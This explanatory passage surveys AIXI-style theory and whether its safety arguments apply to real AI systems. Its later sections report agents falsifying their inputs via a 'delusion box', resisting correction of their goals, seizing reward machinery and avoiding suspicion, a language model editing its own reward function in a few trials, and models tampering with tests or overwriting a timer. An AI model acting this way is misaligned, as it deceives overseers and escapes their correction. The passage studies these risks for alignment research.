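
No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, but this slight uncertainty does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an agent believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then expect turning right to go badly, and it may always turn left for that reason alone.

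Forcing the agent to take a random action occasionally gives it real evidence about both options, if it cannot predict when it will do so. This evidence can still mislead, because an action taken once at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer judges character perfectly. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, but a settled policy of stealing would cost the candidate the job.

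People easily choose to take a ten-dollar bill from a table, but nobody can yet say in general what an embedded agent compares when it makes such a choice. AIXI avoids the question because its Cartesian boundary separates the action from the rest of the world in advance. The puzzle is not a prediction that future machines will leave the money behind.

### What reflective AIXI leaves open

Reflective AIXI solves part of the world-model problem, since its hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. It avoids the five-and-ten problem only as AIXI does, by treating its actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they concede that it still has unlimited computing power and that nobody knows how it would treat its own improvement.

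Demski and Garrabrant regard the unlimited computing power as a major limitation. They accept that a theory can be useful even if nobody can run it, but they object that an agent with unlimited computing power knows every consequence of its beliefs, so a theory of such agents cannot explain how to reason without that knowledge.

Wyeth, a self-described AIXI enthusiast, now agrees that AIXI cannot directly address bounded computation. He had tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but gave up because an agent with AIXI's power would never need a calculator or scratch paper. He also thinks MIRI set a very high bar, because a complete theory of bounded agents would amount to finding something like the best program for a given machine, and even an approximate answer would solve AI in practice. He chose to study embedded agents with unlimited computing power,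 while acknowledging that none could exist in a computationally limited universe.

### Joint AIXI

The simplest way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth recalls that when he first worked with Hutter, he thought this was a brilliant solution. Researchers generally assumed that it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they published one in May 2025. They call the agent joint AIXI.

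Joint AIXI's weakness is that actions also affect how much weight it gives each hypothesis. Suppose the percept always copies the action. One hypothesis predicts this perfectly but gives each of the two possible actions a probability of 0.5, so it assigns each cycle a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another gives the agent's actual actions a probability of 0.9 and the correct percepts 0.8, so it assigns each cycle 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Joint AIXI shifts weight to the second hypothesis, although the first predicts percepts better. AIXI would weight both by their percept predictions alone and favor the first.

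Solomonoff's class usually contains a third hypothesis that is good at both tasks, so a real failure requires a more contrived case. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for a certain uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns that the percept copies the action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero, while the probability AIXI gives it stays above a fixed positive number.

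Normalizing Joint AIXI's predictions restores learning in many environments. The predictions form a semimeasure, so their probabilities may add up to less than one. If Joint AIXI assigns probability 0.6 to the next symbol being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1, normalization divides both by 0.9, giving two thirds and one third. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized predictions converge to the correct percepts in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether the result extends to random environments is an open problem.

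The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there are few guarantees about those choices. Nobody has shown whether the agent itself would ever choose a harmful sequence of actions.

### Agents that do not fully trust themselves

A reflective oracle removes this difficulty by putting the agent's own behavior back among its hypotheses. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI (July 2025) combines joint prediction with such an oracle. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward given everything it has seen, and it predicts its later actions instead of assuming they will be optimal.

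Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues had proposed a similar agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps one model of the environment and another of its own policy. Their convergence results required the agent's true policy to be among those it considers possible, but the researchers gave no example of a class of policies that meets this requirement. Wyeth and colleagues later built one with reflective oracles.

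An agent that predicts its own behavior can doubt that it will carry out its plans. In Wyeth's sink-or-swim example, an agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 0.4 probability of swimming, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays where it is, so it never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, and would value the plan at 1. Building in confidence that the agent will follow its plan would solve the problem, but the agent could then no longer learn that radiation or damage might change its actions.

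Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally in a deterministic environment. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not normally take. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

Self-reflective AIXI also gives a partial answer to the five-and-ten problem. It assigns nonzero probability to every finite history, so it never divides by zero, even after reading its own source code. Researchers do not yet know what it would expect from an action to which it assigns almost no probability.

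### Similar agents

Self-prediction matters most when an agent meets others like itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use for the ordinary dilemma, each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting earns 0.25 more whatever the other agent does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by Google researchers and Hutter in November 2025, analyzes agents that treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. If such an agent believes its twin has a 0.9 probability of making the same choice, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 =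 0.325. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above two thirds.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and its supporters hold that defecting is rational even against a copy.

Agents in this framework can reason this way without reading each other's source code. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and simpler universes get more weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share much of the same program. The agents therefore expect some similarity from the start, and experience can strengthen or weaken that belief.

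The Google researchers and Hutter proved that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, their play approaches a state in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about the results of actions the agents never take, and the agents converge to an equilibrium based on their actual similarities only under further conditions. To show that a suitable set of hypotheses exists, the researchers replaced the reflective oracle with a predictor that can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The hypotheses include every computable universe, so these agents, like AIXI, are idealizations with unlimited computing power.

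## Whether safety results about AIXI apply to real systems (2011 to 2026)

Nobody can build AIXI or its reflective variants, yet researchers have used such agents to argue that real AI systems might seize control of their rewards, fight to survive or resist correction. How far these warnings apply to real systems depends on which features of AIXI the arguments rely on. Three features are doubtful for real systems: the Cartesian boundary, unlimited computing power and the goal of maximizing reward.

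### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave AIXI-style agents a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can rewrite the agent's inputs. At each step, the agent sends the box a small program along with its ordinary action. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent perceives the result. The agent can leave its inputs unchanged or give itself a reward of 1 forever.

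A learning agent does not know at first whether such a box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

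$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent abandons honest work that earns 0.5 by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and the threshold rises to about 91% if honest work earns 0.9.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents with other aims. An agent whose aim is to observe a certain goal being achieved programs the box to produce those observations. An agent whose aim is to predict its inputs correctly makes the box output something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

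Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their code. Once the box supplies full reward, a reward maximizer can lose reward only if its code changes. In a simplified case, where the only alternative code produces a reward of 0 forever, they argued that the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive.

The argument for using the box depends on neither the Cartesian boundary nor unlimited computation. The box is part of the environment, so AIXI can represent it, and an embedded agent could use it too. An agent with limited computation only has to discover the box and compare two values, though it might never discover it. The survival argument removes part of the boundary by exposing the agent's code, but an infinitely fast machine outside the world still runs that code.

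Whether an agent has a motive to falsify its inputs depends mostly on its goal. The argument that agents will have this motive applies to those that judge success by their inputs alone, whether or not those inputs include a reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead defines an agent's goal over its model of the world, which removes the motive.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

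Hibbard argued that such an agent would not replace its goal with an easier one, because it would judge the replacement by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether it would do so depends on how the agent calculates the value of its future. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next.

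Everitt and colleagues used the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games now and would win only 5% after the change, because its utility would no longer depend on winning. They distinguished three kinds of agent, which would value a future game as follows.

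| Agent | How it values the future | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its present policy continues | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting what its changed self will do | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and the realistic agent refuses. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function.

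"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" notes that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, meaning that they don't predict the effects of changing themselves. AIXI has such a view. Hutter coauthored the paper, so his own group proved part of the critics' complaint. The reassuring result about realistic agents applies only to agents that can predict these effects, and it assumes that they already know which actions will change them.

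The reassuring result also depends on the agent being perfectly rational. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misjudge their environment or discount the future incorrectly. They showed that self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goal.

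A realistic agent doesn't have to maximize reward, because the theorem covers other utility functions. If its designers give it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix it. It may also turn off its own learning or exploration when these lower its expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to produce false wins.

### Intervening in the provision of reward

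*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines whether an agent can learn what its rewards stand for. People might send a large reward because they like something about the world, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot has tidied the garden. The robot could test whether its reward depends on the garden or the button by pressing the button while the garden is a mess. If the reward arrives, controlling the button is a surer way to earn reward than gardening, so the robot has a reason to keep people away from the button.

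Cohen argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would kill everyone if six assumptions held. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), he discussed how each might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do | It never tries to explain where its reward comes from |
| It plans rationally, including about what to learn | Its designers make it pessimistic or keep it close to human behavior |
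| It is not strongly biased against the idea that reward comes from physical machinery | It knows only a toy world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test that idea cheaply | It cares only about the near future, so a test costs too much |
| It has some way to intervene in its reward | Designers seal it in a room with its operator during each episode |
| It can outwit the people who try to stop it | AI never becomes that capable |

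None of these assumptions requires a Cartesian boundary. The reward machinery is part of the physical world, and the agent can learn about it without understanding its own hardware. The argument doesn't require unlimited computation either, since the agent only has to form hypotheses as well as humans do. It does require an agent that pursues reward, or some other signal that informs it about its goal. The argument therefore depends more on whether training produces such agents than on whether AIXI can model itself.

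### Would a dangerous system be Cartesian?

Bensinger expected that Cartesian agents would not reliably preserve or improve themselves, so he concluded that AIXI is a poor model of both safe and dangerous AI. He thought a system would have to abandon its Cartesian assumptions before it could improve itself very far.

This is a good reason not to infer a survival drive from plain AIXI, but it does little to weaken the argument about reward. Bensinger himself expected AIXI to seize its reward button and neutralize anyone who might interfere. Self-improvement also doesn't necessarily require an agent to understand itself. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), Wyeth observed that self-improvement currently looks more like faster software engineering than a program rewriting itself. An AI system could write better training code as an ordinary task, without a theory of how that code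 will affect it.

Demski's objection to assuming unlimited computing power is harder to avoid. Wyeth accepts that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all. He hopes to transfer guarantees that survive moderate errors, but he doubts these could be precise enough to give a system human values. He therefore puts more hope in corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it.

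Critics hope for a better theory of limited agents, but Wyeth doubts that an elegant one exists. In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), he criticized a phrase that researchers in MIRI's tradition often use when they argue for delaying AI. He suggested that agency may resemble biological life, which has common principles but many mechanisms.

One commenter replied that the phrase refers to flaws in expected utility maximization, which suggest that a better framework remains to be found. Wyeth answered that maximization works well for ideal agents and that its flaws don't prove a neat replacement exists. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits rise. Wyeth replied that this describes what such a theory would look like if one existed.

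A third commenter, whom Demski had mentioned to Wyeth as someone who thinks the confusion is deep, pointed out that biologists before Darwin also had a large literature but lacked some of the most basic concepts in their field. Wyeth agreed that researchers lack the concepts they need to align AI, but he considered this a narrower and more useful claim than saying they are generally confused about agency.

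### Does training make reward the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the reward argument's main assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). AIXI's formula contains reward as the quantity to maximize, whereas reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a neural network, strengthening the computations that led to reward. Turner argued that the resulting system need not want reward at all. It might want to complete the task, or something else that coincided with reward during training.

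Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza, for example, would choose the reward over the pizza. He later specified that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a system's behavior directly rather than teaching it a model of the world to plan with. AIXI plans with such a model, so his argument does not show that AIXI-like planners would ignore reward.

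Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the rewards from its first attempts to learn what counts as success, and then pursue that. Cohen considers this deliberate reward optimization and expects an agent that has learned the strategy in games to try it elsewhere. He also rejected a comparison with people, who do not spend their lives maximizing dopamine, arguing that many human drives are innate rather than products of reinforcement learning.

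The video-game example shows that a capable agent can use reward as evidence, but it does not show what the agent will do when reward no longer matches success. For example, a player who learns the rules from the score may not want to hack the scoreboard.

Turner returned to the question in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He cited an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which tried to lead the language model Claude gradually towards editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against assuming that trained systems maximize reward, but the experiment covers only direct tampering. A model might also choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward, and researchers have no reliable test for that motive. Even a model that mentions reward in its written reasoning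 may be using the word to mean doing well.

Turner thought that most of what people called reward hacking in 2025 was specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing code that returns the answers a test expects instead of solving the problem. One commenter thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in some sense, and will tamper with the testing code to do it.

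Another commenter recalled a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Someone replied that the timer is like a camera, because it supplies information to the reward calculation but is not part of it. On that reading, the model resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which falsifies the observations that define success. Such behavior can be dangerous even if the model is not seeking a higher reward number, so the delusion box remains a concern despite Turner's distinction.

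Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this training can strengthen existing ideas about seeking reward. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs want reward and apply it to themselves. If so, they also differ from AIXI on the Cartesian boundary, because they have some concept of themselves as trained systems. Even with that concept, they may predict poorly what would happen if someone changed their code or hardware.

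He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone instructs or trains it to be one. He would consider himself wrong if a system without that instruction or training chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal.

### Do powerful learners approach AIXI?

Wyeth expects the gap between AIXI and trained systems to narrow. Today's models do not receive rewards while they work for users, but AI companies want them to keep learning during long tasks. A competent system could then infer from the updates how well it was doing, or its developers could show it the rewards directly.

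He considered three ways in which a superintelligent system might nonetheless stop pursuing reward:

- Rewards might no longer update the system in the same way after training.
- The system might realize that it is an embedded agent and come to see rewards as just another part of physics.
- It might have pursued a close substitute all along, until some new situation separated the substitute from reward.

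Discussions with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the last two. Developers train systems to earn reward across a very wide range of tasks, and he argues that a system that generalizes well should generalize somewhat like AIXI. He also asks why a new date on the calendar would change a system's goal without disrupting its abilities.

One possible answer is that a system that predicts badly will fail at almost any task, so it has a reason to correct itself whatever its goal is. A system with the wrong goal has no such reason, because it can succeed by its own standards. Wyeth is not confident in his argument either, and says his remaining doubts seem to involve embedded agency.

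A commenter objected that AIXI theory leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers chose, because AIXI's goal is part of its definition. Wyeth answered that AIXI still has to learn what produces its rewards. If its prior strongly favors a false explanation, it may pursue reward in bizarre ways and look much like a system that has learned the wrong goal.

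In July 2026, Wyeth and his co-founders announced AIXI Labs, a safety organization that plans to adapt cautious variants of AIXI to language-model agents and test them. The founders believe that reinforcement learners that keep learning over long horizons approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They acknowledge that this claim "needs to be made more rigorous" and that they do not know how closely such learners will approach AIXI. Their open questions include how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses.

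Wyeth himself provisionally treats AIXI as the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning superintelligence, a position that does not depend on convergence. AIXI allows for irreversible catastrophes, whereas textbook reinforcement learning often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake.

One commenter accepted that a series of agents could converge to AIXI, but saw little reason to expect real systems to follow that series. Developers use reward to signal what they want, and they choose training methods that make the signal work. At present they train models on human text and then reward them over short episodes through a fairly secure channel. On this view, developers would move to longer horizons only if the signal still worked, whereas Cohen's argument concerns learners that are defined to ignore what the signal means.

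This selection by developers protects only against failures they notice. Cohen argued that an agent trying to gain power would have to avoid suspicion for a while, so its developers might see nothing wrong with their training method until it was too late. But that reply assumes the agent already pursues reward, which Turner disputes.

The commenter suggested studying assistance games, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants. A convincing case for AIXI Labs' premise would be a series of agents that get steadily better at such games until the last one starts to ignore the person's signals.

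Another reader asked whether a working variant of AIXI would be safe. The lab replied that its variants are theoretical constructs, and that it would sooner argue against training language models to resemble AIXI than for it. It planned to focus more on experiments, starting with its next round of research fellowships.
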